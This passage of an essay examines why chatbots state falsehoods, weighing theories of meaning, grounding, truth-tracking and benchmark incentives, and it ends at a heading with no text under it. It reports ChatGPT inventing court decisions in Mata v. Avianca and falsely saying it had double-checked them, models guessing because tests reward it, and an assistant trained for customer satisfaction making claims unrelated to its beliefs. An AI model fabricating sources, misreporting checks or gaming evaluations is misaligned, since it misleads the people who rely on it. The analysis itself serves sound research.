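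Chatbots name the right capital for country after country so regularly that it is hard to believe their correct answers just happen. A pupil who recites two hundred capitals from a memorised list isn't lucky, even if the pupil has never travelled and couldn't find half the countries on a map, because whoever compiled the list had the capitals right. The remark about sums is also out of date, since models now do mathematics far harder than arithmetic.

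Chatbots also give sensible advice about bears now. A defender of the octopus argument can fairly reply that chatbots were trained on a great many accounts of bear attacks, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people. But the defender then concedes that those accounts passed on information about bears. People wrote them after meeting bears, and if bears behaved differently, the chatbots' advice would be different too.

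The octopus has a causal link to the islands through the telegraph messages it overhears. If it had rained for a month where B lives, B would have complained, and the octopus would have learned to send complaints about rain without knowing what rain is. Once the octopus cuts the cable, it gets no more news from B. If A asks the next morning whether B's roof survived the night, the octopus can send only the sort of thing B would usually have said.

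### Meaningless but informative

Bender and Koller's argument is one of several for the conclusion that chatbot output means nothing. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sorts them into three groups:

- **Causal connections.** A word refers to something only if its use has the right causal or social links to the thing. Some philosophers add that speakers forge these links by intentionally repeating a word they have heard, which a program can't do.
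- **Intentions.** To mean something is to make one's intentions, beliefs or commitments known to others, and a chatbot has none to make known.
- **Conventions.** Words mean what they do because speakers follow conventions, and nobody follows a convention without being able to do otherwise. Driving on the left is a convention, but the beating of a heart is not, and a program's output is more like the heartbeat.

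Only the causal argument includes the claim that there is no link between the world and a model's words. Mallory points out that its supporters seldom explain why a program trained on a huge body of human writing has no link to the causal chains behind the words in that writing.

Mallory accepts that the output is literally meaningless but insists that people learn from it. If he asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and it replies "Ouagadougou", he has in some sense acquired knowledge. He argues that users engage in a kind of make-believe, treating the program as a speaker in order to find out about the real world. People similarly pretend that Italy is a boot when they say that the town of Crotone lies on its arch, which helps a listener find the town. Mallory compares chatbots with scientific instruments, which can also give us knowledge without intending to tell us anything.

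A fuel gauge has no intentions and follows no conventions, but its needle falls as the tank empties. Someone could accept all three arguments that a chatbot's words are meaningless and still think its answers depend on the facts, the way the needle's position depends on the amount of petrol.

### A flat space of tokens

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the transformer, the neural network architecture behind most current language models. They draw on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people make sense of things against a background of time, mood and practical concern. A transformer relates tokens only to other tokens. They call the result a "flat" semantic space, in which nothing corresponds to the order of events or to what people can do with things. The network must also keep adding tokens,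 its training rewards text that resembles human writing, and later training rewards complete answers over refusals. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that the network will write a coherent falsehood when coherence and fact diverge, because it has no option to abstain.

In Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example, a user tells a model that Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo about the heavens and asks how this influenced his philosophy. Aristotle died almost nineteen centuries before Galileo was born, but the model may still describe how Galileo's telescope shaped Aristotle's cosmology. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that current models are less likely to make this mistake. They attribute the improvement to checks added on top, which they say hide the flatness without removing it.

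They also observe that the same model often gives the correct dates for both men when asked directly, which undercuts their explanation. If the model can supply the dates, information about when the two men lived has reached its parameters, and the model fails to use it when the question assumes the error. The claim about abstention is doubtful too. "I don't know" is a string of tokens, so a network that must always add another token can abstain by adding those.

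Flatness, like indifference, applies equally to every question, so by itself it can't explain why models answer questions about Paris correctly but get obscure people's birthdays wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov could answer that flatness explains why models can still make errors on any question. But if they treat every improvement as merely hiding the same defect, it is hard to say what result would count against their view.

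### How words inherit their reference

One premise of the argument from form is that training text consists of bare shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reject this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* by comparing two ways the same sentence could appear. At a picnic, ants crossing the sand leave a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A text message with the same words then arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, but the ants' pattern isn't about anyone.

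Knowledge of Peano doesn't explain the difference, since Mandelkern and Linzen stipulate that all Luke has ever read about him is one short, false sentence. They use externalism to explain how Luke still refers to Peano. On this view, what a word refers to depends largely on the history of its use, not on what the speaker knows. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to the man. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they use the word as tree experts do.

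The words in a training corpus have histories of this kind, whether or not the model has any access to them. If a model reads the sentence that Luke read and then produces it, its "Peano" may refer to Peano just as his does. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether a model counts as part of a language community, and perhaps on whether it can have some minimal intention to use words as the community does. They also leave open that a model's words could refer for another reason. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold that models are outside our language community but that their words refer anyway, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

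Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise an objection about intention in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In one of their cases, Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing whether the speaker meant the animal or the piece of sports equipment. Her report means whatever the first speaker meant, because she is deferring to that speaker. They think such cases are rare. Usually a speaker has one kind of bat in mind, and that intention helps settle what was said, even if every listener thinks the speaker meant the other kind. In their view, a model neither intends to defer to another speaker nor has one kind of bat in mind, so nothing settles what its "bat" means.

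This is a serious objection to the claim that models' words refer. It is a much weaker argument that the facts have no influence on those words, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from the output.

Reference and accuracy are separate. Luke's message refers to Peano and is false. Tree rings refer to nothing, but a botanist can use them to identify dry summers. If a chatbot's sentences were literally meaningless, they couldn't strictly be false, and there would be no hallucinations to explain. But a patient who followed the wrong dose on the screen would still be harmed. To explain the wrong dose, we need to know whether the chatbot would have given a different dose if the safe dose had been different. We can ask that without settling whether its words have meaning.

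### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask what could connect a model's internal states to the world. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes new vectors from these to produce an answer. The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for such internal states to be about something outside language. They must have a suitable causal relation to the thing, so that they carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. A process of selection must also have given them the function of carrying that information. Natural selection did this for the brain cells that detect edges, and training might do it for a network.

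On the causal condition, they point out that people often depend on indirect links. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can talk about it because they learned of it from others, who may also have learned of it secondhand. A language model adds one more link to this chain of testimony.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite evidence that some information about the world reaches language models through their training text. Liétard and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the GPS coordinates of cities from models' internal representations of them. Every model they tested did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The models had picked up geographical information from how people write about places. Such information can also affect what a model produces. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on written records of moves in the board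 game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière later added on the Brains Blog that such networks encode positions in ways that causally affect their output. This is evidence against Hicks, Humphries and Slater's remark in Scientific American that there isn't much reason to connect a chatbot's output with any kind of internal representation.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's case for selection rests mainly on RLHF. Developers often ask raters to favour truthful answers, so training keeps the internal states that help produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of stating facts correctly, and that a false answer is a failure by the model's own standard. As with Wright's account of function, this conclusion depends on what the raters reward, and a rater who doesn't know the answer can reward only what looks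 true. Ratings from experts who check the answers therefore support the argument much better than hurried ratings.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a footnote that something can have a function without performing it well. An animal's predator alarm can be false most of the time and still have the function of detecting predators, because fleeing needlessly is much less harmful than being eaten. A model could likewise have the function of stating facts and often get them wrong.

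Critics question how much the account achieves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but says the problem is still unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by successfully grounding a model if that isn't evidence that the model understands language. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on the blog post, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also select the internal states of a PID controller, the device that holds an oven at a set temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour.

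These may well be sound objections to machine understanding. But a thermometer is causally connected to the temperature, so the comparison supports a causal link even when it is used to deny understanding. Unlike a chatbot working from memory, the oven controller constantly receives fresh temperature readings and turns down the heat when the oven is too hot.

CLIP, an early system that matches pictures with captions, also illustrates the difference between referring to something and being causally connected to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP's training gave it no function that involves the world, so its internal states don't refer to anything outside its data. But CLIP still responds to the picture it is given, since the best-matching caption changes if someone shows it a photograph of a dog and then one of a bus.

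### The compass

Routledge uses a comparison with a compass to explain how a model's words can be accurate, without addressing what they mean. A compass is useful because magnetic and geographic north are usually fairly close together. Likely words and true words can coincide in the same way. After "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most likely next word, "Juliet", also makes the sentence true. Routledge adds that how well this works depends on the quality of the training data and later fine-tuning.

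One of his readers objected that magnetic north isn't geographic north, that the magnetic pole moves, and that a compass becomes erratic close to the pole. The gap between the two norths can be large even far from the poles, although another reader replied that it matters only near them. In Cape Town a compass points roughly 25 degrees west of true north. A hiker there can't detect this error by comparing three compasses, because all three are off by the same angle. Hikers correct for it with a figure printed on the map, which surveyors worked out by comparing compass readings with something independent, such as the stars. Errors that many writers share affect a model in the same way, and more text of the same kind won't reveal them.

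The comparison also overstates how closely a chatbot without tools tracks the facts. A compass needle responds to the field as it is now, whereas the parameters of a finished model are more like an arrow that somebody drew on a map years ago after looking at a compass. The compass guided the drawing, but the arrow doesn't move when the magnetic pole drifts.

### Would the answer have been different?

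The needle and the arrow differ in what would happen if the facts changed. Robert Nozick used conditionals of this kind to define knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). For a true belief to be knowledge, he required that:

1. if the statement were false, the person would not believe it;
2. if the statement were true, the person would believe it.

Nozick meant the second conditional to cover slightly different circumstances in which the statement is still true, so it isn't trivial even for a belief that is already true. Someone who would have changed their mind after reading one misleading headline doesn't satisfy it. Many philosophers reject this definition of knowledge, but the two conditionals are a useful test of a link between facts and words. We can apply them to a chatbot by replacing "believe" with "state", and can treat them as a matter of degree, depending on how often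 the answer would change with the facts.

Australia's parliament chose a site at Dalgety for the capital in 1904, then settled on the Canberra district in 1908. If it had kept to Dalgety, a century of maps, news reports and school quizzes would name Dalgety as the capital, and so would a model trained on them. The first conditional therefore holds for the statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The second also holds because, with Canberra as the capital, a model will still name it if the user rewords the question or the program draws its tokens again.

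Suppose Australia moves its capital after a chatbot has been trained. If the chatbot works from its parameters alone, it will still name Canberra as the capital, because the move hasn't changed those parameters. The first conditional therefore fails for changes after training, however well the model learned its geography.

Whether an answer tracks the truth therefore depends on how the fact could most easily have been different. Capitals hardly ever move, so if Australia's capital were not Canberra, the reason would most likely be an old decision that the training text would have recorded. If a town had a different mayor, the reason would most likely be a recent election, which the training text may not cover. A model can therefore answer both questions by the same process but track the truth only about the capital. Adding a date helps because "The mayor in 2024 was Ms Ortiz" stays true whatever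 voters did in 2026, so the answer goes no further than the training text could support.

The test can also fail for facts older than the training text. Suppose only one web page records that a village cricket club began in 1891. If the club had begun in 1893, the page would probably have given that year instead. But if training left almost no trace of the page in the model's parameters, the model would give the same plausible Victorian date in either case.

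Nozick added that the method has to stay the same when we imagine the facts being different. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. But her actual method was looking at him, which lets her tell whether he is well or ill. Answering from memory and answering from a search result are also different methods, and a chatbot can pass the test with only one of them.

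### Three documents

How closely a model's answers follow the facts also depends on how its sources are related. Suppose three documents answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 0.9 probability of being right. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them are right is

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972$$

If two of the authors copied the third, all three are right or all three are wrong, so the figure falls back to 0.9 and would stay there even with a hundred copies.

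We can measure tracking as the probability that the majority says "yes" when the answer is yes, minus the probability that it says "yes" when the answer is no. A source that always matches the facts scores 1, and one whose answer doesn't depend on them scores 0.

| Sources | Probability that the majority is right | Tracking score |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Three independent documents | 0.972 | 0.972 − 0.028 = 0.944 |
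| Three copies of one document | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Three copies of a claim that nobody checked | 1 or 0, depending on whether the claim happens to be true | 0 |

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the proportions in its text, though it doesn't literally count votes. A model may also learn to give more weight to the style of an encyclopedia than to that of a gossip column. If the documents are independent, a model that always gives the most common answer matches the majority and is right 97.2 per cent of the time, whereas one that draws an answer at random in those proportions is right only 90 per cent of the time on average, because that is the average share of documents that are right.

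The capital of France is like the case of the independent documents, but with far more documents. Travellers, diplomats, mapmakers and journalists have all dealt with Paris themselves, and their occasional errors don't coincide. If each document has a 0.9 chance of being right, the majority of just five independent documents has a 0.991 chance. A rare fact appears in only one document, so the model has at best a 0.9 chance of being right, and it may also fail to retain what it read. That second problem is behind Kalai and colleagues' rule for birthdays that appear only once.

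More sources help only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If most people have a fact wrong, so that each document has a 0.4 probability of being right, the majority view among three documents is right with probability 0.352. Widespread misconceptions can therefore survive in a model because it learned from so many people.

Copied myths are worse still, because the text may never have depended on the fact. People wrote that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon decades before anyone had been there. They would have written this whether or not it was true, so a model that learned only from them would score 0 on tracking, even if the claim had turned out to be correct. Astronauts later reported that they couldn't see the wall, and others wrote articles correcting the myth. A model also trained on those reports and articles has a source that depends on what can be seen from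 the Moon.

Text alone often doesn't show whether documents that agree are independent or copied from one another. If each document is right 90 per cent of the time, three independent documents that agree are right with probability 0.729/0.730, or about 99.9 per cent, while three copies always agree and are right only 90 per cent of the time. Web pages that chatbots write from what they learned in training make independence harder to judge, because they add documents without adding anyone who has observed the facts.

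### The links that are missing

Chatbots therefore have some connection to the truth. For a great many facts, the connection is long and indirect but good enough that the answer would have been different if the fact had been. But if a chatbot works from its parameters alone, changes in the world after its training text ends can't change its answers. Being wrong doesn't change them either, unless someone or something checks them.

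Richer training data wouldn't supply the first missing link. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and a network trained to continue the recordings. The network would have far more information about the world than any text-trained model, but it still couldn't tell whether it is raining in Glasgow this afternoon. Mandelkern and Linzen end with the opposite case. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a screen for exchanging messages. He has seen nothing of the world, but he can learn that it is raining in Glasgow if someone there types it. A chatbot gets news the same way, from whatever the user or a search tool puts into the text.

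Developers update the training route from time to time by releasing a model with a later cutoff, so information about a new mayor may eventually reach the parameters. The delay does little harm for capital cities, which rarely change, but share prices change too quickly for training to keep up.

The lack of a correction route affects old facts as well as new ones. When a user points out a mistake, the chatbot may give the right answer for the rest of that conversation, but its parameters don't change unless the company later uses the correction in training. Until then, the chatbot is as likely as before to tell other users that the cricket club began in 1887.

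## What would each explanation lead us to expect?

A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a cricket club may have no information about the right one, or it may be indifferent to whether the year is right. The wrong answer looks the same either way, so to choose between the explanations we have to ask what else each predicts.

Three of the four explanations are already familiar: chatbots are indifferent in that they have no attitude to truth, they are indifferent in that they are disposed to serve some other end, or their answers have no causal link to the facts. The fourth comes from Kalai and colleagues, who compare models with students in an exam that gives no marks for blank answers. On their account, a model guesses when it has little evidence because training and testing reward guessing.

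A chatbot that guesses to score well and one that flatters its users both answer when they should admit ignorance. The first gives the answer most likely to be right, while the second gives the answer users most want to hear. We can tell them apart only when the answer most likely to be right is one users don't want to hear.

### A lack of concern fits any result

Suppose two chatbots have no attitude to truth, but one answers 60 per cent of a set of questions correctly and the other answers 99 per cent. Knowing that they lack this attitude doesn't help us predict which will do better, and seeing their scores gives us no reason to think that either has it after all. Hicks, Humphries and Slater more or less accept this, since in Scientific American they count ChatGPT's true statements as bullshit along with its false ones.

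Chatbot falsehoods may deserve the name "bullshit", but predicting them requires a further premise about what shapes the answers. *The Polite Liar* supplies one by attributing the indifference to the reward. On this view, any process that rewards statements for seeming convincing, whether or not they are accurate, produces "bullshit without bullshitter". If so, errors should cluster where the convincing answer differs from the true one, and should become rarer if the reward depends on a check of the facts.

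This prediction depends entirely on the reward. If developers replaced hurried raters with careful fact-checkers, we would expect the model to make fewer mistakes, even though it would care no more about truth than before.

### What Hicks, Humphries and Slater predict

Hicks, Humphries and Slater recommend the word "bullshit" partly because they think it helps people predict what chatbots will do. For example, they doubt that connecting a chatbot to a database will make it much more accurate. If developers train the model on the database, its entries only shift the probabilities of words, so the output may resemble the database without matching it. If the model consults the database while answering, it has to turn the user's question into a query, and it may write the wrong query or misinterpret the result. They cite tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT, connected to Wolfram Alpha, improved moderately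 on simple mathematics but still made regular mistakes.

A badly formed query is a poor example of indifference to truth, because a conscientious person new to Wolfram Alpha could make the same mistake. If the model sends the wrong problem, it never receives the right answer, so its causal link to the facts is broken. Better evidence of indifference would be a case where Wolfram Alpha returned the right answer and the model replaced it with something that sounded better.

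They also argue that the word "hallucination" encourages people to correct the model's beliefs and fix its inputs, a strategy they say "has had limited if any success". This conflicts with the missing-route explanation, whose recommended remedy is to fix the inputs. But they were describing the systems of their time, and a poor record with early tools doesn't show that better ones would fail.

Their most general claim is that treating ChatGPT as a hard bullshitter helps people foresee its mistakes, but they don't list the situations they have in mind. We might expect a bluffer to avoid saying "I don't know", give more detail than the evidence supports and stand by the answer under questioning. But a student guessing in an exam also does the first two, so those behaviours don't distinguish bluffing from guessing.

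*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) made a more definite prediction, that a model trained to predict text will do better when the correct output is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. In one task, each "the" in a sentence had swapped places with the word before it, and the model had to restore the original order. GPT-4 did this correctly for an ordinary sentence. It also put each "the" back in a slightly odd sentence that ended "he takes more in", but it changed the ending to the more natural "he takes in more".

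*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test with a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do far better. But the prediction specified where errors should occur, which the bullshit description by itself doesn't do. The word-order task also matters for any test of indifference, because the model had all the information it needed and still shifted towards typical wording, even though "takes in more" would not have pleased anyone more than the correct answer.

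### Where the predictions differ

Indifference as an absence has no column here, because every cell would read "either".

| Observation | Disposition to serve another end | Missing information | Guessing because it pays | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does accuracy rise with how often a fact appears in training text? | Not where a well-known fact is unwelcome | Yes, if the texts depend on the fact | Yes | Missing information and guessing |
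| What happens when someone puts the fact in front of the model? | The error persists if the fact is unwelcome | The error goes away | The error goes away | Missing information and guessing |
| What happens when incentives change and information stays fixed? | False statements rise or fall, even about facts the model has | No more right answers; at most, more abstention | More or less abstention where evidence is thin | Missing information and guessing, largely |
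| Which way do errors lean? | Towards what the listener wants | Towards what is statistically typical | Towards what is statistically typical | Missing information and guessing |
| Does expressed doubt follow accuracy? | Poorly, if sounding sure pays | Not at all, in the strong form | Poorly, until doubt earns credit | All three, while confidence pays |
| Does the model hold unused signs that it is wrong? | Yes, where it has the fact | No, in the strong form | Yes, at least signs that its evidence is thin | Disposition and guessing |
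| What happens when a user challenges the answer? | It moves towards what the user seems to want, even if it was right | It may change, but gets no closer to the truth without new information | Weakly supported answers change and well-supported ones stay | Missing information and guessing, on obscure facts |

Missing information and guessing often lead us to expect the same errors because they explain different parts of each one. The chatbot that gave a time in Tokyo didn't know the time because it had no clock, and it gave one anyway because it guessed. The two explanations conflict only if someone claims that either is enough to explain the error by itself.

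The table leaves out the explanation that chatbots lack a correction route, because it overlaps with the guessing explanation. If developers started to penalise false answers during training, they would create a correction route and also remove the reward for guessing. Either explanation could then account for a drop in falsehoods.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the "strong form" of the missing-route explanation, arguing that a model without grounding can't distinguish statistically plausible patterns from true claims. If so, nothing inside the model should separate its true answers from its plausible false ones. In a weaker version, a model that lacks a fact may still contain some sign that the fact is missing. For example, if it spreads its probability over hundreds of possible birthdays, the spread indicates that any one date is probably wrong.

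Asking the same question several times is an easy way to look for such a spread. A model that is guessing at a birthday should give different dates, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that tests based on agreement between answers miss consistent errors. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it every time. Varied answers are therefore good evidence that the model is unsure, but consistent answers may reflect either a fact or a mistake that it has learned well.

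A model can also get a fact wrong when the fact is in the prompt, because it handles the text badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The correct answer is one. But the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as single letters, and a related model that spelled the word out first counted correctly. We should check that a model can get the fact from the prompt when nobody has a stake in the answer before we blame a disposition to please.

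### The invented decisions in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty with a two-year limit for such claims. The airline had filed for bankruptcy in the meantime, so Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for decisions holding that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT.

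The judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), described what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy paused the deadline for suing. It replied in general terms, noted that the answer depended on the country where the suit was filed, and then argued for his position without citing any decisions. He then asked for "case law in support", "specific holdings" and "more cases". ChatGPT produced them, and six of the decisions he later filed did not exist. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the decisions after the airline and the court could not find them.

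The fakes mixed real parts with invented ones. The best known, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges, two from the court that had supposedly decided it and one from a different court. The docket number given for *Varghese* belonged to another case, and the page reference led to a third. *Varghese* cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a real Supreme Court case from 1996, but gave it a false reference and attributed it to a lower court in 2008. Another fake, *Miller v. United Airlines*, concerned a real crash in 1991 but dated the airline's bankruptcy filing to 1992, about ten years too early.

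The NZ Herald describes an invented economics article of the same kind. The economist David Smerdon suggested that ChatGPT had put it together from words common in the titles of much-cited papers and the name of a much-cited economic historian. Errors like these tend to be statistically typical, as we would expect if the model was filling gaps in its information with likely text.

The decisions also favoured Schwartz's client, as he had requested. This doesn't show that ChatGPT was disposed to please him, because an honest librarian given the same request would also have brought only favourable decisions. To test for that disposition, someone would have had to ask the same question on the airline's behalf, or without taking a side.

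ChatGPT had no law library to search, so the lack of a live route to the facts explains why it couldn't confirm that a decision existed, but not why it supplied one anyway. If no court had ever ruled Schwartz's way, even a complete library would have contained no such cases, and the right answer would have been that there were none. The guessing explanation does better here, because a request for more cases, like an exam question, seems to rule out leaving the answer blank.

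A careful reader could have caught some of the faults without looking anything up, by comparing one paragraph with another. *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to let board an overbooked flight. A third fake, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent. Lack of access to the facts therefore can't be the whole explanation. Indifference would account for these faults, but so would a model too weak to stay consistent over a long text.

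Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. According to his sworn statement, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on two legal databases. He concluded that the program was responding "without regard for the truth", which is close to Frankfurt's definition. Castel found his shifting accounts of this exchange hard to believe. Schwartz had also asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT said they were real. A model that agreed with its user's suspicions would have said they were fake, though a model rewarded for seeming reliable might well have defended its answers.

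ChatGPT wrote "Upon double-checking" in its reply about *Varghese*, but the programmer Simon Willison (2023) points out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* that it could not double-check. A false claim to have checked is close to what Frankfurt meant by misrepresenting what one is up to. Willison's simpler explanation is that people often say they have double-checked when asked whether they are sure, so the training text is probably full of such replies. Both explanations fit ChatGPT's wording equally well.

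Willison also asked ChatGPT to summarize *Varghese* that May. Sometimes it wrote a realistic fake summary, and sometimes it said it could find no information about the case. These inconsistent answers suggest guessing, although OpenAI may have changed the model after Schwartz used it.

### What to vary, and what to fix

The Avianca record can't decide between the explanations because nobody varied anything while holding the rest fixed. Four changes would help:

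- **The information.** Ask the same question with and without a document that contains the answer. If the error disappears, the model was missing the fact. If it remains, and the model can read the document correctly in a neutral setting, a disposition becomes more likely.
- **The listener's wishes.** Give the model the same facts and have two users hope for opposite answers. Only a disposition to please predicts that the answer will follow the user.
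- **The reward.** Train two copies of a model on the same facts with different rewards, or announce a penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model that a wrong answer costs nine points, a right one earns one and "I don't know" earns nothing, so that answering pays only above 90 per cent confidence. If the model then abstains mainly on questions it would have got wrong, it had signs of doubt that it wasn't using.
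- **The check.** Run the same model with and without a step that looks up each claim and sends the failures back. This shows how many errors a correction route can catch, whatever caused them.

*Machine Bullshit* combines two of these changes in a simulated shop. The researchers told an AI assistant that a product had the feature a customer wanted, that it lacked the feature, or nothing about the feature. They compared the assistant before and after training that rewarded customer satisfaction. They also questioned it separately to get its measured belief, the probability it gave to the product having the feature. They treat a false claim as an honest mistake if it follows a mistaken measured belief, and call claims bullshit if they bear little relation to the assistant's measured beliefs.

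Each explanation also suggests its own remedy. If chatbots have no attitude to truth, there is no obvious technical fix, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater mainly ask people to change how they talk about chatbots. If chatbots are disposed to please, the remedy is to change what training rewards, perhaps by having raters check the facts before scoring. If chatbots have no causal route to the facts, they need current sources, a way to search them and a check on the result. To reduce guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose that the main tests of language models stop penalizing "I don't know".

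Some researchers think changing the tests would miss the real cause. The subtitle of *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) describes it as a structural rebuttal to OpenAI's thesis, which is the argument by Kalai and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that if hallucinations are structural, the remedy must be too. Yet the constraints they recommended in their earlier paper would let a model verify, defer or abstain, and Kalai and colleagues also want models to abstain when unsure. If abstention reduced falsehoods, both sides could cite the result as support.

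The wrong remedy can leave much of the problem in place. With a legal database, ChatGPT could have found that *Varghese* didn't exist. But the fake opinion also cited real decisions, with correct names and references, for points they didn't support. A model with access to every decision could still misdescribe them in the client's favour, and checking only that each case existed wouldn't catch those errors.

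## Why do models state falsehoods when the training text carries the facts?

Adam Kalai finished his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. In May 2025 he and his colleagues asked three chatbots for its title, without web search. ChatGPT named the right university but gave the year as 2002 and invented a title about boosting and online algorithms. DeepSeek placed the thesis at Harvard in 2005 and Meta's Llama at MIT in 2007, each under a different invented title. Theses appear in library catalogues, CVs and the reference lists of later papers, so the training text very probably contained the right answer.

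In a 2025 preprint, Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that pretraining produces falsehoods even when every sentence in the training text is true, and that the usual ways of testing models then reward guessing. The version that *Nature* published in April 2026 adds an experiment.

### From sorting statements to generating them

The argument starts from an easier task than writing, which is telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half come from the training text and are true, and the other half are false statements picked at random. Kalai and colleagues call the job of sorting this pile "Is-It-Valid". Any language model can do it, because a model gives every text a probability, and we can label a text valid if its probability exceeds a cutoff. They prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods, at roughly twice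 the rate at which it missorts:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid texts, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible texts that contain an error, and bars around a set denote its number of members. The distribution of the training text is $p$, and the model's distribution is $\hat{p}$.

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text generated by the model contains an error.
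- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that the model missorts when the cutoff is $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.
- $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong and few to be right.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap $|\hat{p}(\mathcal{T})-p(\mathcal{T})|$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts whose probability under the model exceeds the cutoff.

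This is an unusual sense of calibration, because $\delta$ compares the model's output with the training text and does not depend on any confidence the model states. A model that abstains much more often than abstentions appear in its training text can have a large $\delta$ even if its stated confidence is always accurate.

The theorem by Kalai and colleagues assumes that the set of plausible texts is finite and that the training text contains no errors. They expect more hallucination when the text contains errors. They assume nothing about the transformer or about producing text one word at a time, both of which Ackermann and Emanuilov treat as causes of the problem.

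Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels all 365 statements invalid and is wrong only about the true one. The true statement makes up half the test examples, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No statement passes the cutoff, so $\delta$ is 0. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7 per cent.

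The factor of two comes from the make-up of the pile. A false text above the cutoff makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the pile, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the sorting errors. If true texts below the cutoff make up a fifth of real text, a calibrated model must also put about a fifth of its probability below the cutoff. Few of the texts there are true, and none has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so nearly all of that fifth goes to false texts.

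Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If the model put too much or too little probability above the cutoff, multiplying all those probabilities by a common factor and then rescaling the total to one would lower the training loss. Training that has reached a minimum has therefore already made this correction.

A model can avoid the errors implied by the inequality if its outputs differ from its training text. If it always outputs "I don't know" where the text would give a date, it makes no errors, but $\delta$ rises to 1 and the lower limit falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models with no further training. They point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

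*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. It argues that suitable training data and a suitable algorithm can make the chance of hallucination, meaning a wrong output on an input drawn from a given distribution, negligible. For birthdays, suitable data would have to include the birthday of almost everyone users ask about.

### What one-off facts reveal

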